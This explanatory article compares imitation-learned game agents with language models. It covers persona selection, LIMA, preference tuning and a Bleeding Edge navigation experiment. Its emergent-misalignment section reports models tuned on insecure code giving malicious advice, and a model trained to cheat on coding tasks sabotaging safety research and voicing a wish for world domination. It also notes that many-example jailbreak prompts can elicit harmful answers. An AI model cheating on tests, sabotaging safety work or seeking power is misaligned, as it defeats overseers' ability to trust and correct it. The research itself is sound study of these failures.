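# Why selecting a behavior learned from human gameplay differs from selecting a language model's persona

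## How models that imitate people are steered, in text and in games

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded behavior, usually that of humans. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Some game-playing agents also begin this way, by learning to press the buttons that human players pressed. Both can then reproduce a wide range of human behavior, but their developers want only part of that range, such as the behavior of a helpful assistant or a competent teammate.

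Narrowing a language model's range of behavior can take very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did it with 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment tuning only teaches the model which style or format to use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes tuning as selecting and refining a character that the model could already imitate. A game agent that has copied thousands of players shares a training method with language models, so if this account is right, the agent might seem just as easy to steer, since it has presumably already learned to imitate the wanted player.

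### One objective, two kinds of recording

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens people wrote as probable as possible. The text already contains the correct next token at each point, so nobody has to label the data.

Behavior cloning does this with actions. It trains a policy, meaning the function that gives the agent's action (or its probabilities) from what it has observed, by supervised learning to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation. The data are trajectories, each one a recorded run of observations and actions, and the usual loss, summed over every step of every trajectory, is

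loss = − Σ log π(action taken | what the player had observed so far)

where π is the policy. Put "token" for "action" and "the text so far" for the observations, and the formula is next-token prediction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accordingly treat language modeling as one instance of behavior cloning, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) contains the same reduction.

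The equivalence covers only the training objective, not what happens when the model runs. When a language model writes an answer, each action simply appends the chosen token to the text. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* how much this simplifies the problem. A conversation is less simple because another person also adds text. In a game, the physics and opponents respond to each button press, and the picture on the screen changes.

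The training data also differ. Game agents usually learn from play data, which are recordings of what people saw and pressed. Most of these recordings don't include a statement of what the players were trying to do. Cloning a large, mixed set of them produces a base policy, comparable to a language model that has only been pretrained.

### How developers tune the imitator

The simplest next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep the same loss but train the model on a smaller set of demonstrations, picked or written to show the behavior they want.

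Demonstrations are expensive, though, and some behavior is easier to recognize than to perform. Preference tuning therefore changes a model with judgments that one output or trajectory is better than another. Its modern form comes from games and simulated robots, and language models inherited it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network r that gives each clip a score, using a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

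P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If A scores 3 points higher, it predicts about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. For each comparison the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which falls as the preferred option's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The predictions and the loss depend only on score differences, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

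Once developers have a reward model, they use it for reinforcement learning. The model being trained produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For language models, the objective normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this step. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole sequence to GPT-3. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Their labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

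Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the model before tuning and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). That term is nearly impossible to compute, but it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is an ordinary classification loss:

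loss = − log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The model generates nothing new during this training. A fixed file of comparisons is enough.

### The imitator as a mixture

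The idea that tuning selects something has a standard formal version. Let z stand for whatever the recording leaves out about the person acting: their skill, goals, mood, habits. Then the imitator is a mixture,

p(trajectory) = Σ_z p(z) · p(trajectory | z)

and one can imagine generating a trajectory by first drawing a z and then acting as that z would. In text, z is roughly a persona, a character the model can imitate, with traits that show up together across many situations. In a game it might be a novice, an expert or a vandal. It might also be no more than a mode, one of several distinct ways people act in the same situation, such as going left or going right.

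Kang, Wright and colleagues (*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, 2026) describe pretrained language models as mixtures of this kind, and *PICLe* (2024) uses the same decomposition. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024) extend the analogy to a model trained to imitate human players of the video game Bleeding Edge. There is good reason to expect a mixture, because minimizing the loss above pushes the model toward the distribution of human behavior, which came from many different people.

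The formula alone has almost no content, however, because any distribution can be split into a weighted sum in endless ways. The substantive claim is that some split has a manageable number of coherent components, and that tuning mostly moves weight between them. Results from Kang and colleagues partly support this. They compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. For the pretrained models, human text was about as predictable as their own output. For the tuned models, their own output was very predictable and human text was markedly less so. So pretraining approximates the human spread and tuning narrows it, but a model could also become narrow without settling on one coherent z.

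A developer can make a model more likely to produce a particular behavior without training it, by using a conditioning input, which is anything fed to a fixed model to change what it does, such as a text prompt. The effect lasts only while the input is present. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes prompts like "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". The examples in the prompt make one hidden pattern (name, then nationality) much more probable than the others, and the model follows it.

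Tuning can make such a shift permanent. The closed-form policy that Rafailov and colleagues start from has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this explicit, treating π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If each trajectory reveals its z and the reward depends only on z, tuning is pure selection, because it makes the mixture weights proportional to p(z) · exp(r(z)/β) and leaves every component unchanged. If two trajectories from the same z earn different rewards, tuning also changes the component itself.

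Selection can take only a few examples. Suppose the wanted z has a prior weight of 5%, and each example is three times as likely under it as under the rest of the mixture. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each independent example triples them. The weight on the wanted z rises from 5% to 14%, 32%, 59%, 81% and, after the fifth example, 93%.

If the wanted z starts at 0.1% instead of 5%, reaching the same level takes nine examples instead of five. If it starts at 5% but each example is only 1.2 times as likely under it as under the alternatives, reaching that level takes about thirty. In this calculation, ambiguous examples increase the number needed much more than a low starting probability does. Real training follows gradients and does not compute Bayes' rule, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the result of any particular experiment.

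### What "a little data is enough" takes for granted

The calculation works only if the mixture already includes the wanted z, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero. Xie and colleagues include this condition in their proof. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues more generally that the probability a pretrained model places on good responses is necessary and sufficient for later tuning to succeed.

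In practice, a nonzero starting probability is too weak a requirement. Clay and colleagues rewarded language models only for producing one exact movie quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned it after 40 training steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Because the models also differ in size, these results don't establish a universal threshold. The arithmetic above assumes that someone supplies examples of the rare behavior, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must produce the behavior itself before a reward can reinforce it. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, tuning could instill behavior that the base model almost never produced. But the model is then learning something new, so the argument for small data no longer applies.

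The model must also execute the wanted z competently. Because p(trajectory | z) is fixed in the formula, if the component labeled "expert" imitates experts clumsily, putting all the weight on it produces a consistently clumsy agent.

Each example must also be strong evidence for the wanted z. Xie and colleagues call this condition distinguishability. The information an example carries about the hidden pattern must outweigh the noise created by the unusual way a prompt joins examples. Longer examples help because each additional token can help distinguish one pattern from another.

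One z also has to govern behavior across many situations, because otherwise examples from one situation don't help predict behavior in the others. If a game had fifty kinds of situation and players' choices in them were unrelated, five examples would no longer be enough. The developer would need five for each kind, or 250 in all. Fewer examples are enough when behavior is correlated across situations, so that a few courteous answers about cooking also make courteous answers about taxes more likely.

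There are four suspected reasons why game agents fit these assumptions less well than language models do:

- A game agent acts in a closed loop, where its actions determine what it observes next, and small action errors can grow as they lead it into situations its training data did not cover. This compounding error threatens competent execution.
- Its actions are controller settings, and a policy that takes in only the screen has nothing to prompt. That threatens the strength of the evidence, because a single joystick position is compatible with almost any intention.
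- Its data mix players of different styles and skill, and a player who aims well may navigate badly. This threatens the idea that one z governs many situations.
- Its recordings rarely state a task, so a detour may be a flanking maneuver or a wrong turn. This again threatens the strength of the evidence.

Text and gameplay data both come from a mix of people. Rafailov and colleagues describe the writers behind a language model's training data as varied in goals and skill. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to recognize without asserting it in half its answers. Text and gameplay may differ in how neatly this variation groups into distinct behaviors.

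### Few judgments, or little interaction

"Small data" can mean that people supply few judgments or demonstrations, or that the agent plays little during tuning. The amount of play matters for online training, in which the agent learns from new trajectories it produces by acting in the game.

Training an agent from human feedback can take far less human time than time in the environment. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and their raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent still had to carry out the rest, and the researchers estimated that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Jelley and colleagues got an accurate reward model from about 100 comparisons. A rule generated the comparisons, but the researchers estimate that a person could make them in under an hour. They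 then ran 9,600 episodes in the game, around a day of play.

The demands of interaction are easy to overlook in text, because producing another answer takes only some computation, and direct preference optimization doesn't generate new answers during training. A modern console game often has to run in real time to render its images, so interaction can become a greater burden than computation.

People can only compare behavior that the agent actually produces. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) identifies this as a weakness of preference learning that starts from random play. An agent that reaches few parts of the game produces clips that look much alike, so the person judging them can give little useful feedback. The paper's solution was to train the agent to imitate human demonstrations first, so that even the earliest clips gave people something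 worth choosing between.

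## Language models: what a thousand examples can select

Much of the confidence that a little data can turn an imitator into an assistant comes from LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023 with the ordinary supervised loss and no preference data. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, tuning teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should be enough, since it only has to indicate a format.

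### A thousand answers in one voice

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from community websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were similar in style. The Stack Exchange filter removed answers written in the first person, and many of the handwritten answers acknowledge the question before answering it. In terms of the mixture described earlier, each example is good evidence because the subject keeps changing while the writer seems to stay the same.

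Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, choosing the answer they preferred or saying that neither was better. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These were the versions available in April 2023. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, judging that 44 met the prompt's requirements and rating 25 excellent.

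LIMA did about as well on requests unlike anything in its training set. Of 20 answers to such requests, 9 were excellent and 4 failed. It was less reliable on safety. Only 13 training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

The main comparison measures whether people like an answer, which is most of what one wants to know about parenting advice or a short story. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can reason, and later criticism starts from this limitation.

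### Which words tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of tuning by comparing a tuned model with its untuned base model, token by token. They had the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

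Across 1,000 questions put to a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the token it chose was also the untuned base model's top choice 77.7% of the time, and among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The chosen tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". In one example, where the answer was "Chihuahua", the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. Disagreements were concentrated near the start of an answer. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue fluently by itself.

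These small percentages of changed tokens are compatible with a large change in behavior. At every position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, so its own mistakes never had a chance to build up. A cloned player, by contrast, has to continue from its own earlier actions. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer, since one that opens with "sorry" continues very differently from one that opens with "Here". The comparison does support the claim that most of the content was already available once the kind of answer had been settled.

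Lin and colleagues then tried prompting base models instead of tuning them. They put a general instruction and three example exchanges before each question. The example answers affirm the question, list points in detail and close with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. On a test of 1,000 instructions, scored for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, the prompted base models matched or beat their tuned versions, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

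### Tuning as evidence about a character

Besides a style, an assistant has character traits, such as how honest and careful it is. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the persona selection model, an account of where these traits come from.

Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over characters. When the model has to write the lines of an "Assistant" in a chat transcript, the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training episode, consisting of a prompt x and a response y, then counts as evidence, shifting weight toward characters who would plausibly answer x with y and away from the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation conditions it further. This would explain why some people can get harmful answers by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant that complies with everything, since those examples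 become overwhelming evidence about which Assistant is speaking.

So far, this is the mixture from the previous section, with tuning as Bayes' rule. But Marks and colleagues also expect tuning to refine the character, for example by making it especially knowledgeable, and their account allows tuning to add new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. They claim that these refinements stay roughly within the space of characters from pretraining.

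If they are right, examples from one narrow field should affect behavior in others whenever the examples reveal something about the character. The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced and extended a result from earlier that year. After being tuned on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that the users had not asked for, GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, but stronger. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Tuning on good advice about the same subjects caused no such change.

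Writing insecure code and robbing a bank are very different tasks, but the same sort of person might do both. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to slip a vulnerability into someone's program, so each training example of insecure code shifts the model toward malicious characters. Those characters might also suggest robbing a bank when a user asks how to make money.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of this inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate directions that people can often interpret. One direction, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active after the bad tuning. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed them. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the misalignment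 again spread. Because a reward is a single number and can't specify a character, they suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

Other work points to pretraining as the source. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to such features in four open models, and repeatedly retrieved stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer a model after all its tuning. This is good evidence that tuning reuses characters, though it may do other things as well.

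#### Asking for the bad behavior

The persona account also predicts a strange remedy, which is to have the user in each training example ask for insecure code. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would then both write it, so under Bayes' rule the example would not shift weight toward either.

Marks and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the wider misbehavior disappeared. They compare the two cases to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

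Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy more systematically in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removed it at test time. Broad misalignment fell sharply for models tuned on insecure code, on cheating and even on odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but the models still learned the narrow behavior. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code, but not flaws in the code, did not reduce broad misalignment. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model everywhere. This explanation fits persona selection but doesn't require it, and these experiments can't really separate the two.

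The remedy also doesn't work completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models that passed the usual tests and added cues from the training data to the prompts. With these cues, GPT-4.1 tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes gave misaligned answers. Diluting the bad data didn't prevent this either. After tuning on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less on standard questions, but 31% of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 benign examples restored good behavior after tuning on insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit misalignment with coding cues after 10,000 benign examples.

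Persona selection can accommodate this because the distribution over characters always depends on the context. But the theory explains less if the selected character can depend on whether the answer is a Python string. A developer with few examples needs to know how broadly the model will generalize from them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They tuned 120 models, covering four behaviors and 15 system prompts, and measured how far each behavior spread to other prompts. One behavior, a habit of mentioning goblins, spread widely when models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but not when they learned it under some other prompts. In general, the further a training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more narrowly the behavior applied afterward. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model family and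 0.59 for the other. The researchers propose that a default character influences all the others, so changing it changes behavior nearly everywhere.

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure whether it is the whole explanation, since tuning might also give a model goals that belong to no character. They are also unsure whether the account will stay accurate, because longer, more intensive tuning may produce assistants that are less like the characters learned in pretraining. The scale of such tuning grew substantially in 2025, and they expect it to keep growing.

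### Style comes quickly, reasoning does not

Persona selection is mainly about character. The superficial alignment hypothesis also covers capability, and there it has run into more trouble.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. They scored the models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, using tasks with right answers. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. For the mathematics and multi-step questions, they also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall.

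They also tested LIMA's dataset by tuning one copy of Llama-3 8B on its 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model, so such judgments aren't always this misleading. But in mathematics it favored answers written in the manner of a good assistant, almost regardless of whether they were right, which is a serious problem for any test of the hypothesis that relies on preferences alone.

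Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the shallow part of tuning physically. A language model's last step is a linear layer that turns its internal state into scores for each possible next token. They froze everything before that layer in a base model and trained only the layer itself to match the probabilities of the tuned model. This can change which tokens the model favors, but not how it relates the words in the text to one another. For Llama-2 7B the results were:

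| Version | Math problems solved | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 34% |
| Base model with the three-example prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 41% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 42% |
| Only the last layer changed | 14.0% | 0.00 | 66% |
| Fully tuned chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 68% |

On average across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, changing the last layer recovered all the gains in safety and toxicity, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. For example, on a math problem about a bakery order, the base model added three unit prices and stopped at $203. With the new last layer, it worked through the order step by step, as the tuned model did, and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but it added them up to $894 instead of $694.

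Small datasets also seem to select the traits their examples display, rather than "the assistant" as a package. The table shows that LIMA's examples made toxicity slightly worse, while three examples containing disclaimers removed it.

Whether any of this refutes the original hypothesis depends on what counts as a new capability. Raghavendra and colleagues take the steady improvement in reasoning as a sign that models don't learn all their capabilities in pretraining, but accuracy could also rise steadily if thousands of examples were gradually drawing out a capability the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviors a model can already reach more likely from expanding the set of behaviors it can reach, and argues that supervised tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

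### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to get past this by replacing "knowledge" and "capabilities" with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

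They then define C(T_δ | θ) in the same way, except that the program may use a pretrained model with parameters θ, and the model does not count toward the program's length. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded each one's length and performance. The programs contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a compact set of changes to the model's parameters. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and parameter changes at the longest. LIMA's thousand examples and Lin and colleagues' three can therefore be compared by program length.

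The lengths can be very short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. With about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph in a standard image dataset, it reached 78.4%. For the smaller SmolLM3, though, performance on the same task leveled off only at around 6 gigabytes. After these models' developers had tuned them, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. (The developers' tuning data included training examples for this benchmark, which may explain part of the drop.)

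Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that adaptation often takes only kilobytes of information. Pretraining makes strong performance reachable, though sometimes only through a very long program, and tuning shortens that program. On this view, Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is consistent with their conclusion, because a small program can reach a high score without reaching the highest possible one. In response to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that training only the last layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and they see no reason to reserve the word "superficial" for this kind of change.

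The new definition is clearer, though it sets no threshold for "superficial" and gives only a trade-off between program length and performance. It also loses something that matters for small data, because it counts the finished program but not the data and trial and error that went into finding it. A compact parameter change might come from a very large dataset, so a short program shows that a small change is enough, but not that a few examples would find it.

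Preferences carry especially little information. A judgment that A is better than B provides at most one bit, so 1,000 judgments could specify less than a quarter of that 4,358-bit program. A shorter program might exist, but most of the wanted behavior has to be in the model already.

### What makes text favorable

Language models have an advantage here because a developer can describe or show the wanted behavior in text, the medium the model learned from. This advantage has little to do with the training algorithm. Pretraining text contains many instructions followed by someone carrying them out, and many character descriptions followed by that character speaking. "You always speak in Spanish" works as a prompt because the model was trained on many examples of what tends to follow such a sentence.

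A paragraph about vaccines also reveals something about its author's education, tone and trust in institutions. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels by using this kind of information, because reliable sources share features, such as formality, that let a model group them. In one test, they tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question truthfully, before it began its answer. Their predictions were better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

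The most important advantage may be that traits occur together. Joshi and colleagues tuned a model on true answers to some questions about common misconceptions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, and training on a fifth of the data worked about as well as training on four fifths. Some of this rise may reflect quirks of the test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although tuning on false answers lowered them to 31%.

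Some traits go together more tightly than others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, then measured how often they did so in that field and in others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line, and the line was often similar across models. Sycophancy learned on legal questions showed up about as often in finance or sports. Unsafe advice carried over less readily, and for one pair of fields, one model's line was far flatter than those of the other four.

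Joshi and colleagues also tested where this kind of transfer comes from, using a small, fully controlled setting. They trained small networks from scratch on equations generated by several artificial agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol might stand for addition or subtraction depending on the agent. In one version, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers then introduced new agents whose equations covered only some of the operators, and tested how the network completed equations with the rest. In the first version, the network extended an agent's truthfulness to operators that had not appeared in that agent's equations. In the second, it could not do so reliably. The networks had the same design and training, so the difference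 came from whether an agent's truthfulness about one operator predicted its truthfulness about others.

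## Bleeding Edge: steering a cloned player to one of three exits

A video game allows a test similar to Joshi and colleagues' experiment, with starting positions in place of operators. In 2024, Jelley and colleagues put an agent cloned from players of the console game Bleeding Edge through each stage of the language-model recipe, and succeeded in making it always leave its starting island by the same exit. Roughly a hundred comparisons were enough to convey the preference, but the agent needed about a day of play to adopt it. It also learned to take the left exit much more easily than the right.

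In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues recast the paper as an argument that developers should train agents the way they train language models, and they now call the experiment a proof of concept.

### The island and the agent

Bleeding Edge (2020) is an online game for two teams of four. Each player picks one of thirteen characters and views the action from behind that character, with a camera the player can turn. On the map in this experiment, a team starts at one of four nearby spawn points on a small launch island. To reach the main island, a player crosses to one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the character onto different parts of it. The best choice depends on where the opponents are, so people use all three.

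The crossing takes about ten seconds for an agent that makes no mistakes. An agent that presses buttons at random never makes it across. The task is a good test of selection because its three modes, left, middle and right, are easy to tell apart and all appear in the human recordings. The researchers wanted one agent that always took the left jumppad and another that always took the right.

The game's servers saved matches as replay files that included every player's controller actions. From these, Jelley and colleagues extracted 71,940 player trajectories, totaling 9,875 hours (a little over a year) of play. They did not filter the recordings for skill or purpose.

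The base policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 103 million parameters. Ten times a second, it receives the screen image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and sets the 12 buttons and two joysticks of a gamepad. Each joystick's horizontal and vertical position is rounded to one of 11 values, so the policy makes 16 separate choices per step. It doesn't receive its position on the map or a goal.

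The policy's memory also holds only the last 32 frames, or about three seconds, whereas a language model can keep a description of its character in its context for an entire conversation. Only this agent's position and recent movement can show that it is "a player who goes right." The researchers started test runs with an empty memory, so at first the agent had no history to draw on, and its choice of exit had to come from how it reacted to the view from its spawn point.

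### From 56% to 89%

In 1,000 test runs, the base policy reached some jumppad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, as human players do.

Several things could explain the other 44%. Some of it may be faithful imitation, because people don't always head straight for a jumppad, and the agent's routes included detours and runs with no clear destination. Jelley, Cao and colleagues point out on the project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, that more data and a larger model don't enable a cloned agent to tell expert from novice behavior. The test also differed from the recordings. All thirteen characters appear in the training data, many with custom outfits, but the tests used only one, called Ninja. In the recordings, an animation and earlier play come before the crossing, whereas the test began with neither. Compounding error may have contributed too. The 56% combines all these factors,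 so it is a poor measure of how well the agent had learned to navigate.

The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on 300 recorded trajectories, 100 for each jumppad. Each trajectory used Ninja, went directly to a jumppad and stopped there. They lasted around ten seconds each, for a total of 50 minutes of play, or about 1/12,000 of the original data. The fine-tuned agent reached a jumppad in 89% of runs and went to each of the three roughly equally often.

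The jump from 56% to 89% is weak evidence that fine-tuning was selecting something the agent already knew, even though the result looks a lot like LIMA, where a small, clean dataset turned a general imitator into something useful. The researchers also trained an identical network from scratch on the same 300 trajectories, and it reached a jumppad in about 80% of runs, more than the base policy managed after training on a year of recorded play. For a task this short, the small dataset could teach most of the navigation by itself.

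The network trained from scratch took the left jumppad in fewer than 10% of runs, although a third of its examples went left. The pretrained agent took it in more than 30%. So pretraining also seems to have helped the agent keep all three modes when it had few examples of each. Networks with 4 million and 25 million parameters, also trained from scratch, failed more often than the large one.

The researchers also noticed that the pretrained agent would miss a jumppad, hit the wall behind it, then turn around and go back. None of the 300 trajectories shows this, since they all go straight to a jumppad. Agents trained only on those trajectories kept running into the wall, presumably because the view was new to them and moving forward was the most common action in their data. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is the experiment's best sign of a capability that came from pretraining and survived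 tuning. Such a capability is valuable in a closed loop because perfect demonstrations never show how to recover from a mistake.

### What a hundred comparisons taught

The researchers recorded 2,400 runs by the fine-tuned agent for comparison and set aside 1,400 of them for testing. They ranked the runs using a simple rule instead of human judges. A run that reached the wanted jumppad ranked above one that reached another jumppad, which ranked above one that reached none. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher.

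Jelley and colleagues compared every run in a training set with every other. With M runs, that gives M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, so 1,000 runs produce about 500,000 and 15 runs produce 105. The smallest useful datasets were smaller than the number of comparisons suggests, because all 105 comparisons follow from a single ranking of 15 runs. With 15! possible rankings, that ranking carries at most about 40 bits, and the 15 runs together last at most two and a half minutes. Jelley and colleagues suggest that human judges also rank several runs at once. Someone who ranks five runs supplies ten comparisons, or two per run watched, while someone who judges separate pairs supplies half a comparison per run.

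The researchers built the reward model by adding a small network to the fine-tuned agent's transformer, which they left unchanged. The network turned the transformer's output into a score for the whole run. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted over 90% of the test comparisons correctly, and with 500,000, nearly all of them. A second version that replaced the transformer with a fixed random transformation of the pixels did worse at every dataset size. So by learning to predict button presses, the transformer had also learned to represent what the preference depended on. This supports the analogy with language models, whose reward models often start from a pretrained model for the same reason.

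The 90% figure may overstate how well the reward model distinguished between jumppads. The agent's runs were split about evenly among the jumppads, so about 45% of pairs must have fallen within the same group, where only the length of the run mattered. Length is easy to detect because the researchers padded shorter runs with black images. A reward model could get all of those pairs right, misjudge almost a fifth of the pairs that depended on the jumppad, and still score 90%. Even so, the reward model with 100 comparisons was good enough to train an agent to go left.

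When the target was the right-hand jumppad, the accuracy of the version with random pixel features fell as the number of comparisons grew, down to about 20%, far worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reward short runs from the bottom-left spawn point, where 84% of the successful right-going runs began, instead of runs that ended at the right-hand jumppad.

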